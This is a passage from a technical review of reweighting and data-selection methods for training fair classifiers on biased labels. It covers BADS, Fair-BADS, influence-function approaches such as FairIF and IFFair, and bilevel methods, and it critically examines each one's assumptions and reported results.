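Here x stands for the applicant's features, c expresses the fairness criterion and λ sets the strength of the bias. For demographic parity, c depends only on group and label. The bias therefore multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group, and weighting the examples can reverse it. If the labeller divided group B's odds by 4, the group's positive examples need four times the weight of its negative ones. Jiang and Nachum scale each pair of weights to add up to 1, which gives 0.8 for positive examples and 0.2 for negative ones.

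Take two applicants from group B, one strong and one weak:

| | Strong applicant | Weak applicant |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of "suitable" | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| True odds | 4 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Recorded odds | 1 to 1 | 1 to 16 |
| Recorded probability | 0.50 | 0.059 |
| Recorded probability × weight, "suitable" | 0.40 | 0.047 |
| Recorded probability × weight, "unsuitable" | 0.10 | 0.188 |
| Share "suitable" after weighting | 0.80 | 0.20 |
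| Total weight | 0.50 | 0.235 |

The weights restore both true probabilities, but they also give the weak applicant less than half the total weight of the strong one. The theorem allows for this shift in the mix of applicants. Training on the weighted data is equivalent to training on true labels from a population with fewer weak applicants from group B. A flexible enough model still learns the right probability for each kind of applicant, but a simpler one may trade accuracy on weak applicants for accuracy on strong ones.

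Jiang and Nachum also prove that, with the right weights and smoothly varying probabilities, the learned model approaches the true label probabilities as the data grow. The guaranteed rate is slow. With D features, the error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(4 + 2D)), where n is the number of examples. Halving the bound takes about 17 million times as much data with ten features, or 256 times as much if the data effectively vary in only two dimensions.

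The hiring data do not satisfy the assumption about the labeller. If a person's features make it certain that they are suitable, their true odds are infinite and remain so when divided by any number. The assumed labeller would therefore never label such a person unsuitable, but the company's recruiters did so for 20 out of 30. A large enough weight on group B's positive labels still makes the model accept these applicants, but the theorem no longer guarantees the right probabilities.

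A test on handwritten digits suggests that the method tolerates such violations. Jiang and Nachum changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2", even though a clear 7 is almost certainly not a 2. The method's only outside information was that 10% of the digits should be twos. An unweighted model reached 88.18% accuracy on the true labels, the weighted model 96.16%, and a model trained on the true labels 97.85%.

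Across five fairness datasets and four fairness criteria, the weighted model had a smaller violation than ordinary training and two other corrections in 15 of 20 comparisons, but sometimes with a large increase in error. On data about crime in US communities, it cut the demographic parity violation from 0.42 to 0.01 but raised the error rate from 11.6% to 30.1%. The datasets have no separate true labels, so the higher error rate could reflect worse predictions or disagreement with biased labels.

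BADS can represent Jiang and Nachum's weights, because their weight for a positive label, e^λ / (1 + e^λ), is the sigmoid of λ. But their algorithm finds λ by repeatedly retraining the model and measuring how far it violates the fairness criterion, while BADS adjusts weights according to losses. The theorem does not show that those adjustments lead to the same weights, and it concerns weights shared by everyone with the same group and label. The existence of suitable weights is encouraging for BADS, but experiments have to show whether it finds useful ones.

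### BADS on unbalanced and mislabelled data

Xu and colleagues tested whether BADS could compensate for having few examples of one digit, using the training set of 4,975 nines and 25 fours. The reference set had another 25 images of each digit, and the test set included both digits in normal numbers. BADS was the most accurate method. It exceeded 90% accuracy, as did a bilevel method and a model trained only on the reference set, but a model trained on all the data with equal weights did not. BADS also gave the fours higher weights than the nines, as a fairness application would need it to do for an under-represented group.

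Their photograph test, on CIFAR-10, used randomly corrupted labels. BADS had the highest accuracy at all three noise levels, but its lead depended heavily on the amount of noise:

| Wrong labels | Result |
|---|---|
| 20% | All methods reached about 80%, with BADS slightly ahead |
| 50% | All methods except the bilevel one exceeded 60%, with BADS clearly ahead |
| 80% | BADS led the bilevel method by 15 points and methods without data selection by 20 |

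When half the labels were wrong, the mislabelled images also received lower weights. But in longer runs, every method's test accuracy fell after 50,000 steps as the networks began to fit the wrong labels, though it fell more slowly for BADS and the bilevel method.

Even 80% noise is easier to handle in one respect than the bias in the hiring file, because the correct label can still be the most common one. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine other classes, 20% of cat images are still labeled "cat", while each wrong label gets only about 9%. In the hiring file, the most common label for group B's suitable applicants is "unsuitable", so a model can't find the correct labels by following the majority. None of Xu and colleagues' experiments had demographic groups or labels that were wrong more often for one group.

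They also used BADS to fine-tune OpenLLaMA 3B, a language model with three billion parameters, on a mixture of four instruction datasets. The reference sets were small, with 285 questions for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 25 for each of the other three tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | BADS | All data, equal weights | Reference set only | AskLLM-O | ClassAct |
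|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26.59 | 25.16 | 25.51 | 25.55 | 24.90 |
| ARC-challenge | 34.39 | 33.79 | 32.08 | 35.15 | 31.91 |
| ARC-easy | 67.00 | 64.65 | 52.23 | 66.88 | 67.34 |
| HellaSwag | 52.91 | 51.97 | 52.07 | 53.71 | 52.09 |

ClassAct uses small auxiliary models to score how learnable each example is, and AskLLM-O uses a language model to rate them. BADS improved on equal weights by 0.6 to 2.4 points. Xu and colleagues write that BADS beat every method except AskLLM-O on every task, but ClassAct scored slightly higher than BADS on ARC-easy. The MMLU scores mean little, because guessing among four options gives 25%.

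The weights in this experiment were much smaller than intended. The target average was 0.05, but the four datasets' average weights ranged from 0.0005 to 0.0063. With a prior width of 0.001 times the number of examples, the total weight was more than 40 prior widths below its target. The prior evidently had little effect on the weights, as one would expect from the batch formula with only three examples per batch. BADS still ranked the datasets plausibly, giving higher weights to the two that people had written from scratch than to the two built from existing benchmarks.

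The clearest advantage of BADS over bilevel optimisation is that it needs less time and memory. On a text-generation task, 100 training steps took 61 seconds with either ordinary training or BADS, and 113 seconds with the bilevel method. Ordinary training used 9.2 gigabytes of graphics memory, BADS used 14.7, and the bilevel method used 22.4. Xu and colleagues left the bilevel method out of the language-model experiment because it needed too much memory.

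### A separate posterior for each group

Fair-BADS adds demographic groups to this framework. Zhang and colleagues published it in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference. They worry that a single posterior may mostly reflect the larger group, so they begin with a separate one for each group. For the company, one posterior would describe plausible models and weights given group A's records and the whole reference set, and the other would do the same given group B's records and the whole reference set.

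The reference set has to meet a demanding condition. Zhang and colleagues assume that it comes from a distribution in which

p(features, label, group) = p(label | features) × p(features) × p(group)

This means that the label depends only on the features and that the features are independent of group. Education and work experience would have to follow the same distribution in groups A and B. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author, uses the same formula and calls it an idealised condition that does not occur in practice. Having a panel reassess old applications without knowing anyone's group does not make the applicants' backgrounds alike.

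To represent a posterior, Fair-BADS uses 20 particles per group. Each particle is one complete guess, consisting of a set of model parameters and a weight for every record in the group. Stein variational gradient descent moves the particles together. If z stands for a particle, M for the number of particles and ε for the step size, the update is

zᵢ ← zᵢ + (ε/M) × Σⱼ [k(zⱼ, zᵢ) × gradient of log p(zⱼ) + gradient of k(zⱼ, zᵢ)]

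The kernel k measures how similar two particles are, and ranges from near 1 for neighbours to near 0 for distant particles. The first term in the brackets moves a particle towards higher probability, in a direction averaged over its neighbours. The second term pushes neighbouring particles apart so that they do not all converge to the same point. BADS uses random noise for this purpose, whereas the new update is deterministic.

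*Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2016) explains that with a single particle and the usual kernel, the method reduces to ordinary gradient ascent towards the most probable value. The same happens to each particle separately if the kernel's bandwidth, the distance over which particles affect one another, shrinks to zero. This could matter for Fair-BADS, where Zhang and colleagues use a bandwidth of 0.1 and acknowledge that their kernel may work less well in high-dimensional spaces. Two networks with 11 million parameters that differ by 0.01 in each parameter have a squared distance of 1,100. At a fixed bandwidth of 0.1, their similarity is practically zero, so 20 particles would behave like 20 independent training runs. However, the bandwidth is described as adaptive, and scaling it to the typical distance between particles would avoid the problem.

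The particles also weaken the computational argument for the method. BADS's computational savings over bilevel optimisation came from training only one model, but two groups with 20 particles each require 40 sets of model parameters, unless the particles share parts of the network. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as scalable but report no running times or memory use.

### The central distribution and the pull towards it

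Fair-BADS then combines the group posteriors by calculating a central distribution, also made of 20 particles, that is as close as possible to all of them. Every group counts equally, whatever its size. Zhang and colleagues offer three ways to measure closeness.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least effort needed to turn one into the other, as if each were a pile of material. *Personalized Bayesian Federated Learning with Wasserstein Barycenter Aggregation* (2025) uses this distance to combine models from separate computers, and Fair-BADS takes its particle scheme from that paper. Suppose each particle is a single number, group A's particles are at 1 and 5, and group B's are at 3 and 9. Pairing 1 with 3 and 5 with 9 gives squared distances of 4 and 16, which total 20. The other pairing gives 64 and 4, which total 68. The first pairing has the smaller total, so the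 central particles lie at its midpoints, 2 and 7.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity of particles within each distribution with the average similarity between distributions. An f-divergence compares the probability densities at each point. Fair-BADS smooths the particles into a continuous density, then uses the Jensen–Shannon version. Neither MMD nor the Jensen–Shannon divergence has a simple formula for the central particles, so Fair-BADS finds them by gradient descent.

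Each group's particles then move to increase

log p_fair(z) = log p_group(z) + log p_central(z)

The first term favours particles that fit their own group's weighted records and the reference set, while the second favours particles close to the central ones. The company's models for groups A and B would gradually become more alike, though neither group's records would entirely determine the result. The two terms can conflict, but Zhang and colleagues show that small steps still improve the fit to the group's posterior if the pull towards the centre is weak enough, and they suggest a multiplier to control that pull.

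### What alignment can and cannot guarantee

Two bounds support the method. Write D_A and D_B for the distances of the groups' posteriors from the centre. C_A and C_B are constants that limit how much each group's average loss can change per unit of distance. With two groups, the first bound is

| loss under central models − average of the groups' losses under their own models | ≤ ½ × (C_A × D_A + C_B × D_B)

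If the group posteriors are close to the centre, then the central models perform about as well as the separate ones do on average. The second bound concerns the difference between the groups:

| group A's loss − group B's loss | ≤ C_A × D_A + C_B × D_B + K

K is the largest difference between the two groups' losses under any of the central models. The proof has three steps. Replacing group A's models with the central ones changes A's loss by at most C_A × D_A. Evaluating the central models on group B instead of group A changes the loss by at most K. Replacing the central models with group B's own models changes B's loss by at most C_B × D_B.

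Alignment shrinks the distances but does not change K, the largest gap the shared models produce. If C is 2 for both groups, both distances are 0.05, and K is 0.3, the bound is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5. Perfect alignment reduces the bound to 0.3.

Ordinary training already has perfect alignment in this sense because it fits one model to everyone. The distance between group A's model and group B's is zero, so K accounts for all of the disparity. Aligning separate models therefore gives no reason to expect a smaller gap than ordinary training produces. Any improvement has to come from the reference set and the instance weights, which can lower K by changing the shared models.

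Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that alignment cannot eliminate this term. They say it typically decreases as the central models reach low losses and the weights of harmful examples fall, but they report no measurements of it. They prove that it vanishes if the central distribution converges to a single model and set of weights for which all groups have equal losses, but this assumes most of what a fairness guarantee would need to establish.

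The bounds also require a bounded loss. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the predicted probability of the recorded label approaches zero, so an implementation would have to cap it. And equal losses do not imply equal true positive rates. If the labels are biased, a model can fit both groups' records equally well while rejecting suitable people in only one group.

### Results on face images

Zhang and colleagues tested Fair-BADS on predicting gender from face photographs in three datasets. The groups were races in UTKFace, White and Black people in FairFace, and people with and without heavy makeup in LFW-A. The team corrupted labels at different rates for different groups, using a scheme from Wick and colleagues' *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), which argues that biased test labels create a false conflict between accuracy and fairness.

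The table compares ordinary training, BADS and the Wasserstein version of Fair-BADS at bias levels of 0.2 and 0.4. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Dataset and bias | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: BADS | Accuracy: Fair-BADS | Equal opportunity gap: ordinary | Gap: BADS | Gap: Fair-BADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, 0.2 | 84.8% | 81.6% | 85.1% | 0.088 | 0.141 | 0.116 |
| UTKFace, 0.4 | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.7% | 0.291 | 0.303 | 0.309 |
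| LFW-A, 0.2 | 88.4% | 88.4% | 90.2% | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| LFW-A, 0.4 | 82.1% | 83.4% | 85.9% | 0.192 | 0.122 | 0.052 |
| FairFace, 0.2 | 71.6% | 66.1% | 71.8% | 0.198 | 0.203 | 0.165 |
| FairFace, 0.4 | 65.6% | 63.2% | 66.2% | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.350 |

LFW-A at 0.4 provides the best evidence for the method. BADS cut the equal opportunity gap from 0.192 to 0.122, and Fair-BADS cut it to 0.052 while also raising accuracy by almost four points over ordinary training. The standard deviations across runs were 0.048, 0.025 and 0.019, so the difference between ordinary training and Fair-BADS is large compared with the variation. The MMD and f-divergence versions had gaps of 0.090 and 0.079.

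Elsewhere the results are mixed. At both bias levels, Fair-BADS had a smaller gap than ordinary training on FairFace but a larger one on UTKFace. At the 0.4 bias level, the UTKFace gaps were 0.291 for ordinary training and 0.309 for Fair-BADS, with standard deviations of 0.032 and 0.040, so the difference is too small to establish from three runs. Plain BADS supports the case for learned weights even less, with a larger gap than ordinary training in four of the six settings and lower accuracy in four.

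Fair-BADS did better on demographic parity, where its gap was smaller than ordinary training's in five settings and equal in the sixth. The largest improvement was again on LFW-A at 0.4, from 0.273 to 0.162. Fair-BADS also had the highest accuracy of the three methods in all six settings, although its advantage over ordinary training was under one point in three of them.

On UTKFace at a bias of 0.2, the f-divergence version has an oddly high equal opportunity gap of 0.286, more than three times that of ordinary training. The table gives the same figure at a bias of 0.4, so one of the two may be a copying error.

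Zhang and colleagues report that on UTKFace the Wasserstein version significantly outperformed BADS in accuracy and fairness at all bias levels, with p < 0.001 in paired t-tests. This claim can't include the equal opportunity gap at bias level 0.4, where BADS did slightly better. The significance level is also puzzling, because with three pairs of runs, a two-sided test reaches p < 0.001 only if the average difference is about 18 times the standard deviation of the differences. For accuracy at bias level 0.2, the published figures allow a ratio of about 3. The tests must therefore have used more data than the three runs in that setting, perhaps by combining bias levels or comparing individual images.

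Another experiment, at a bias of 0.4, varied the type of network. All three versions had equal opportunity gaps of 0.003 or less with two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and gaps of 0.073 to 0.079 with ViT-B/16, a transformer. The transformer was the most accurate. There are no results for ordinary training on the same networks, so it is unclear how much of the difference in gaps comes from Fair-BADS.

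### A very low sparsity level and a plus sign

Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.005. If β is the target for the average weight, as they describe it, a group of 5,000 images has a target total weight of 25. Yet if the bias level is the share of labels corrupted, at least 60% of the labels should be right even at the higher level. Xu and colleagues also used 0.005 for the digits, but they used 0.8 for photographs with many wrong labels.

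With so little weight on the training data, the model would learn mainly from the reference set. Any improvement over ordinary training could then come from access to clean labels rather than from choosing training examples well. A model trained on the reference set alone would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison does not include one. The setting is also ambiguous because the description of the experiments calls β the "weight prior strength", which could mean that β multiplies the penalty rather than setting the target for the average weight. In that case, the target is unknown.

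The preprint's formula for the logarithm of the posterior raises another doubt. It subtracts the weighted training loss but adds the squared distance between the total weight and its target:

… + (W − β × N)²

A higher log-posterior means a more probable combination of model and weights, so the plus sign makes weight totals far from the target more probable. The text describes the term as a regulariser that keeps the average weight near β, which requires a minus sign. The plus sign may only be a misprint, but it would matter greatly in code. If 5,000 weights started at 0.5, their total would be 2,500, far above the target of 25. With a plus sign, the prior would drive them all towards 1, and Fair-BADS would train on nearly all the biased data at full weight.

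With the minus sign, the same prior initially pushes each weight down with a force of 2 × (2,500 − 25) = 4,950. A typical loss is around 1, so differences in loss between correct and wrong labels hardly matter until the total weight has fallen close to the target. By then most weights are on the flat end of the sigmoid, where they change slowly.

### Different people in the same position

Fair-BADS compares whole particles, including their weight vectors, but the seventh weight in group A's vector belongs to a different person from the seventh in group B's. If Ana is seventh in her group and Carla is seventh in hers, the central particle contains an average of their weights. The pull towards the centre then lowers the weight of Ana's correct label and raises the weight of Carla's wrong one.

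The distance between the groups also depends on the order of the records. If group A's two weights are 1 and 0, and group B's are 0 and 1, the squared distance between the vectors is 2. Swapping group B's two records reduces it to 0, although the data are the same. This affects all three measures of closeness, because each depends on particle positions. With records in random order, the alignment pulls each weight towards that of an arbitrary person in the other group, which tends to make the weights worse at separating correct labels from wrong ones.

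When two groups differ in size, Zhang and colleagues pad the smaller group's vector with zeros until both vectors have the same length. They prove that this padding preserves the distance between two distributions for the same group, but the alignment compares distributions for different groups, so the proof does not apply to it.

The zeros in the empty positions may still count toward a group's total weight, because the printed formula applies the sigmoid to each entry and the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. If group A had 60 records and group B had 40, group B's 20 empty positions would add 10 to its total weight. With β = 0.005 the target is only 0.3, so the prior would push the 40 real weights down to compensate for the empty positions. An implementation can avoid this by excluding those positions from the sum.

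Fair-BADS could easily avoid the problems with order and padding by aligning only the model parameters, which have the same meaning for every group, and letting each group keep its own weights. Alternatively, it could use a weight network, as BADS usually does, and align that network's parameters.

### Whether the right examples lose weight

Zhang and colleagues show that the two groups' weight distributions grow closer during training and are almost identical by the end, which they take as evidence that the selection is unbiased. But label bias affects groups unequally, so a method that discounts the right examples should usually produce different distributions.

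In the hiring file, all of group A's labels are correct, and 20 of group B's 50 are wrong. Ideal weights would be 0 for those 20 people and 1 for everyone else. Giving both groups group A's weight distribution would keep the 20 wrong labels at full weight, while using group B's would give 20 correct labels in group A a weight of 0. The prior could also make the distributions match even if the weights failed to separate correct labels from wrong ones, since it pushes nearly all weights in both groups in the same direction.

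A direct test would compare the weights of examples with corrupted and uncorrupted labels within each group. It would require no extra data, because the team corrupted the labels and knows which ones changed. Xu and colleagues made this comparison for their noisy photographs, though not within groups. Zhang, Li and colleagues made a similar check in their earlier paper by measuring the share of selected examples with biased labels.

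That earlier method also chooses examples differently, building on a rule that favours examples with a high loss under the current model and a low loss under a model trained on trusted data. The rule selects correct labels that the current model has not yet learned and excludes most wrong labels, which usually have a high loss under both models. Fair-BADS has no second model to make this distinction. Its weights depend on losses under the model it is training, and if that model has already learned the recruiters' bias, group B's correct labels are the ones with high losses.

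## The case for setting weights by their effect on the disparity

BADS and Fair-BADS set the weights using the training losses, without calculating the gap between groups. A model that fits the reference set is meant to treat the groups alike as well, but it may not. If 45 of the company's 50 reference applicants come from group A, a model can fit the set well overall and still reject most of group B's suitable applicants. On UTKFace, Fair-BADS had a wider equal opportunity gap than ordinary training. Some researchers therefore measure the gap itself, estimate how much each training example adds to it, and choose weights that shrink it.

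### How one example changes the gap

Retraining the model without a record shows exactly what that record does, but testing every record this way takes one training run each. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, estimate the same effect from a single trained model. At the end of training, the records' pulls on the parameters cancel out. Raising the weight of record i by a small amount δ upsets that balance and shifts the parameters by about −δ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of lossᵢ). Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which measures how strongly the data resist a shift in each direction. The gap then changes by

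change in gap ≈ −δ × (gradient of gap)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of lossᵢ)

In the earlier example, group B's 30 suitable applicants have 10 correct and 20 wrong labels, and an ordinary model gives each of them a probability of one-third. We assume that a single parameter, the log-odds, controls that probability and that the average for group A's suitable applicants stays at 0.9. The gap in average probability is then 56.7 percentage points.

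The gradient of the loss is 1/3 for a wrong label and −2/3 for a correct one. H is 30 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 6.67, and the gradient of the gap is −0.222. Removing one wrong label means δ = −1, so the gap changes by −0.222 × 0.333 / 6.67 = −0.011, which narrows it by 1.1 points. Removing one correct label widens it by 2.2 points.

The formula therefore lowers the weight of the wrong labels even though the model has already learned the recruiters' bias. BADS would lower the weight of the correct labels, because they have the higher loss. But influence measures a label's effect on the gap and does not show whether the label is correct. If the 20 rejected applicants were in fact unsuitable and only looked like the other 10, the influence values would be the same.

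The estimate is also a straight-line extrapolation, and it gets worse as more weight changes:

| Wrong labels removed | Predicted narrowing | Narrowing after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 | 10.0 points | 14.3 points |
| 15 | 16.7 points | 33.3 points |

### Li and Liu's linear program

Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, turned this formula into a weighting method. For each training record they estimate how its removal would affect the gap and the total loss on a validation set, which is held-out data with known group membership. If dᵢ = 1 − wᵢ is the weight taken from record i, they solve

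minimise d₁ + … + d_N, subject to

- predicted change in the gap = −(current gap)
- predicted change in validation loss ≤ 0
- every dᵢ between 0 and 1

This is a linear program, because every line is a sum of the d's times fixed numbers. Li (2023) reports in a plain-language summary with the same title that solving it takes a few seconds for more than 30,000 records. If no weights can close the gap, a second program narrows it as far as possible while removing at most a fraction α of the total weight. The team never needed an α above 0.15.

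A true positive rate has no useful gradient because it jumps whenever someone's score crosses the decision threshold. Li and Liu instead use the difference in average loss on positive examples between groups, and this substitution adds a second source of error.

They prove that some set of weights narrows the estimated gap without raising the estimated validation loss. The proof assumes that the gap is not already at a local minimum, that its gradient is not parallel to that of the validation loss, and that the training gradients cover every direction in which the parameters can move. Under those conditions, some change in the parameters narrows the gap without raising the loss, and some choice of weights produces that change. The guarantee covers only the estimates, not the retrained model's results on new people, and full demographic parity still reduces accuracy when base rates differ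 between groups.

Li and Liu tested the method with logistic regression on four tabular datasets and with a small neural network on two of them. In most settings the gap narrowed while accuracy held steady or rose slightly. In a few, accuracy fell slightly but the gap became much smaller. They also checked the approximation on the Adult dataset. When they removed 500 records one at a time, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. When they removed groups of 250 together, the two were still highly correlated but the errors were larger, so they added two correction factors to the final method and tuned them on the validation set.

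*Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) uses influence in a related way, to improve an already trained classifier by dropping selected training points without refitting it.

### FairIF

Wang, Wu and He (2022), in *FairIF*, target two gaps at once, in the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Their method minimises

(predicted true positive gap)² + (predicted true negative gap)² + λ × (size of the weight changes)

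and then retrains the model with the new weights. Unlike Li and Liu's, the weights can rise as well as fall. No constraint protects accuracy directly, but the last term keeps the changes small, which also keeps the extrapolation within a range where it is more reliable.

The table compares equal opportunity gaps for FairIF, ordinary training and the best of the other methods in each test. CFair and ARL train a second, adversarial model, and DOMIND uses the group labels of the training data.

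| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: FairIF | Gap: ordinary | Gap: FairIF | Smallest gap among other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 69.8% | 69.0% | 0.303 | 0.265 | 0.237 (DOMIND) |
| German Credit | 75.5% | 74.7% | 0.041 | 0.024 | 0.020 (CFair) |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 0.220 | 0.218 | 0.163 (Li and Liu) |
| FairFace | 86.7% | 86.6% | 0.061 | 0.011 | 0.013 (ARL) |
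| CelebA (celebrity photos) | 95.4% | 95.4% | 0.498 | 0.315 | 0.348 (DOMIND) |

FairIF did best on the two image datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy, though a large gap remains on CelebA. On all three tabular datasets, another method had a smaller equal opportunity gap, and on COMPAS FairIF barely changed it. The Adult figures need some caution because other teams' unweighted logistic regressions reach about 83% accuracy on that dataset.

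FairIF also reduced the gaps of three pretrained image networks, by 50% to 78% on FairFace and by 8% to 24% on CelebA. On CelebA it remedied under-representation by giving the most extra weight to blond men, who are rare in the data, and reducing the weight of blond women. The controlled tests, on digits with coloured backgrounds, likewise varied the sizes of groups and classes and the mix of classes within each group, but never the correctness of the labels. In one test, with unequal class sizes and a small convolutional network, FairIF raised the equal opportunity gap from 0.001 to 0.003.

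### IFFair

In *IFFair*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate how removing a training record would change the total loss in each group. Records whose removal would help the disadvantaged group more than the advantaged one become candidates for less weight. One version gives all candidates the same reduced weight, while the other finds a separate weight for each by solving a linear program much like Li and Liu's.

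IFFair calculates these effects on the training records. When an unregularised model has fully fitted those records, the gradients of the two groups' total losses are equal and opposite. To first order, any change that lowers one group's total loss then raises the other's by the same amount. The sum stays the same, so an accuracy constraint calculated on the same records would restrict nothing. Li and Liu avoid this by using separate validation data.

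The experiments covered seven datasets and four measures: the demographic parity gap, the gap in false positive rates (which the paper calls equality of opportunity), a combined gap in true and false positive rates, and the gap in error rates. With logistic regression, IFFair had the smaller disparity in 254 of 304 comparisons with other methods. That count makes IFFair look somewhat better than it is, because many of the other methods were weak. IFFair ranked first in 10 of the 28 pairings of dataset and measure.

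With a neural network it came first in half of the 28 pairings. Its closest rival, IPW-SY, simply weights each record by the inverse frequency of its combination of group and label. The table shows demographic parity gaps and accuracy for the network:

| Dataset | Gap: ordinary | Gap: IPW-SY | Gap: IFFair | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: IPW-SY | Accuracy: IFFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 96.9% | 92.7% | 96.8% |
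| German Credit | 0.135 | 0.253 | 0.040 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| LSAC (law students) | 0.039 | 0.046 | 0.029 | 90.6% | 77.1% | 90.7% |
| Adult | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.173 | 84.2% | 80.3% | 84.1% |
| COMPAS | 0.160 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 62.0% | 59.2% | 61.7% |
| Communities and Crime | 0.432 | 0.320 | 0.382 | 81.0% | 74.4% | 79.5% |
| MEPS (medical care) | 0.116 | 0.087 | 0.071 | 85.2% | 78.5% | 85.2% |

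The simple formula won clearly on COMPAS and on Communities and Crime, but it usually lowered accuracy by several points. IFFair's advantage is that it lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Li and Liu's method also beat IFFair on Adult, with a gap of 0.160 to 0.168 depending on the version. The results include no measure of variation between runs, and this matters most for German Credit, which has only 1,000 people.

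### An outer loop for the sufficiency rule

The influence methods above calculate the weights once, from the original model. A bilevel method keeps adjusting them as the model changes, and its outer loop can optimize a fairness objective instead of the reference loss.

Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting*, aim to satisfy the sufficiency rule, which requires that among people who receive the same prediction, the same share of each group is truly positive. In the company's test on 100 new applicants, 90% of shortlisted applicants from group A and 94% from group B were suitable. Among the rejected, 15% of group A and 44% of group B were suitable. The sufficiency gap is the average of the two differences, about 16 points. The paper's motivating case is a health care algorithm that gave the same score to black patients and white patients even though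 the black patients were considerably sicker. When base rates differ between groups, sufficiency generally conflicts with both demographic parity and equalized odds.

The outer objective adds up each group's loss and a penalty, the squared gradient of that loss with respect to the model's final layer. The gradient is zero when the final layer is the best one for that group, so a low penalty in both groups means that one classifier suits both. Earlier work added this penalty, called IRMv1, directly to the training loss. Zhao and colleagues object that a large network can drive the penalty to zero on the training data and still rely on features that track group membership, so they use the penalty to choose the data instead.

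Each training example has a probability sᵢ of selection. In every round the method draws a subset, trains a model on it, measures the outer objective R and updates

s ← s − η × R × (gradient of the log probability of the drawn subset)

Subsets with a high R thus become less likely than subsets with a low R. The update avoids differentiating through the inner training, which is usually the part of bilevel optimisation that takes the most compute, but each update still requires a trained model.

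After every update the method adjusts the probabilities so that they add up to no more than K, the largest number of examples it may select on average. On CelebA, K was 10,000 out of about 82,000 training images. K is a hard limit, whereas the sparsity prior in BADS sets a soft target, which the total weight missed by a wide margin in the language-model experiment. The prior also keeps the weights from vanishing. A cap does not, but the outer objective does so here, because R rises when the subset is too small to train a good model. With either a cap or a prior, the user must guess how much data to keep. In the team's tests, both accuracy and the sufficiency gap improved as K grew and then levelled off.

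| Dataset | Gap: ordinary | Gap: Li and Liu | Gap: IRMv1 penalty | Gap: Zhao and colleagues | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.068 | 0.028 | 76.8% | 76.3% |
| CelebA | 0.210 | 0.104 | 0.088 | 0.045 | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| Adult | 0.160 | 0.068 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 83.1% | 82.7% |
| COMPAS | 0.276 | 0.156 | 0.078 | 0.068 | 65.2% | 64.7% |

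The direct penalty did slightly better on Adult and slightly worse on COMPAS, but both differences are smaller than the variation across the five runs. The method has a clear advantage only on toxic comments and CelebA. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks used there, but in both cases they started from features extracted by a pretrained network, so the explanation remains uncertain. Li and Liu's method, which targets other measures, widened the sufficiency gap on toxic comments.

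### One weight per group

*Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization: An Efficient Bilevel Framework* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) presents BADR, which learns a single weight for each group. The inner loop minimises the weighted sum of the groups' average losses, and the outer loop adjusts the weights to minimise a fairness measure the user chooses. BADR also uses a form of influence. One of its running variables approaches −H⁻¹ × (gradient of the fairness measure), and multiplying this variable by the gradient of a group's loss gives the effect of that group's weight on the fairness measure. BADR updates the variable at every step as the model changes.

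The weights are restricted to groups because minimising a weighted sum of group losses yields, under mild conditions, a Pareto-efficient model, meaning that no group's loss can fall without another's rising. Fairness penalties can produce models that are worse than necessary for every group. Weights that also depend on the label, such as Kamiran and Calders's, do not guarantee Pareto efficiency.

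When labels are biased, though, the restriction is a serious problem. Doubling group B's weight makes its 10 correct and 20 wrong labels count as 20 and 40. If the features reveal group membership, the best-fitting rule still rejects all 30 suitable applicants. Pareto efficiency does not help either, since it refers to losses on the recorded labels.

Tanji and colleagues tested BADR on eleven datasets with seven fairness measures. They report that it improved the chosen measure over its baselines without reducing test accuracy. Like BADR, the baselines all produce Pareto-efficient models, and they include equal group weights and minimising the worst group's loss. The experiments therefore do not show how BADR compares with weighting individual examples. The models were all linear, and the convergence proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which rules out deep networks.

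### What the methods require

Li and Liu's method and FairIF require group labels only for the validation set. IFFair, BADR and the sufficiency method also require them for the training data, where privacy rules or missing records can make those labels unavailable.

The influence formula assumes a strictly convex loss, so that training has one solution and H has an inverse. Regularised logistic regression satisfies this assumption, but deep networks do not. H would also have about 130 trillion entries for ResNet-18, which has 11.4 million parameters. Li and Liu, like Yang and colleagues, calculate influence for the last layer only, which ignores whatever the earlier layers have learned about group membership. FairIF's results on images suggest that rough estimates can still produce useful weights, but the close match Li and Liu found between estimates and retraining was on tabular data.

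A gap that disappears on the validation set can also reappear on new people. Wang and colleagues bound the difference between the validation gap and the gap on new people for FairIF. One term of their bound is 3 × √(log(2/δ) / 2m), where m is the size of the validation set and δ is now the accepted chance that the bound fails. At δ = 0.05, that term alone is 13 percentage points for 1,000 people and 29 points for 200, the size of Li and Liu's validation set for German Credit. Actual differences are usually smaller than such bounds, but most of the gaps in the tables above are also smaller than 29 points.

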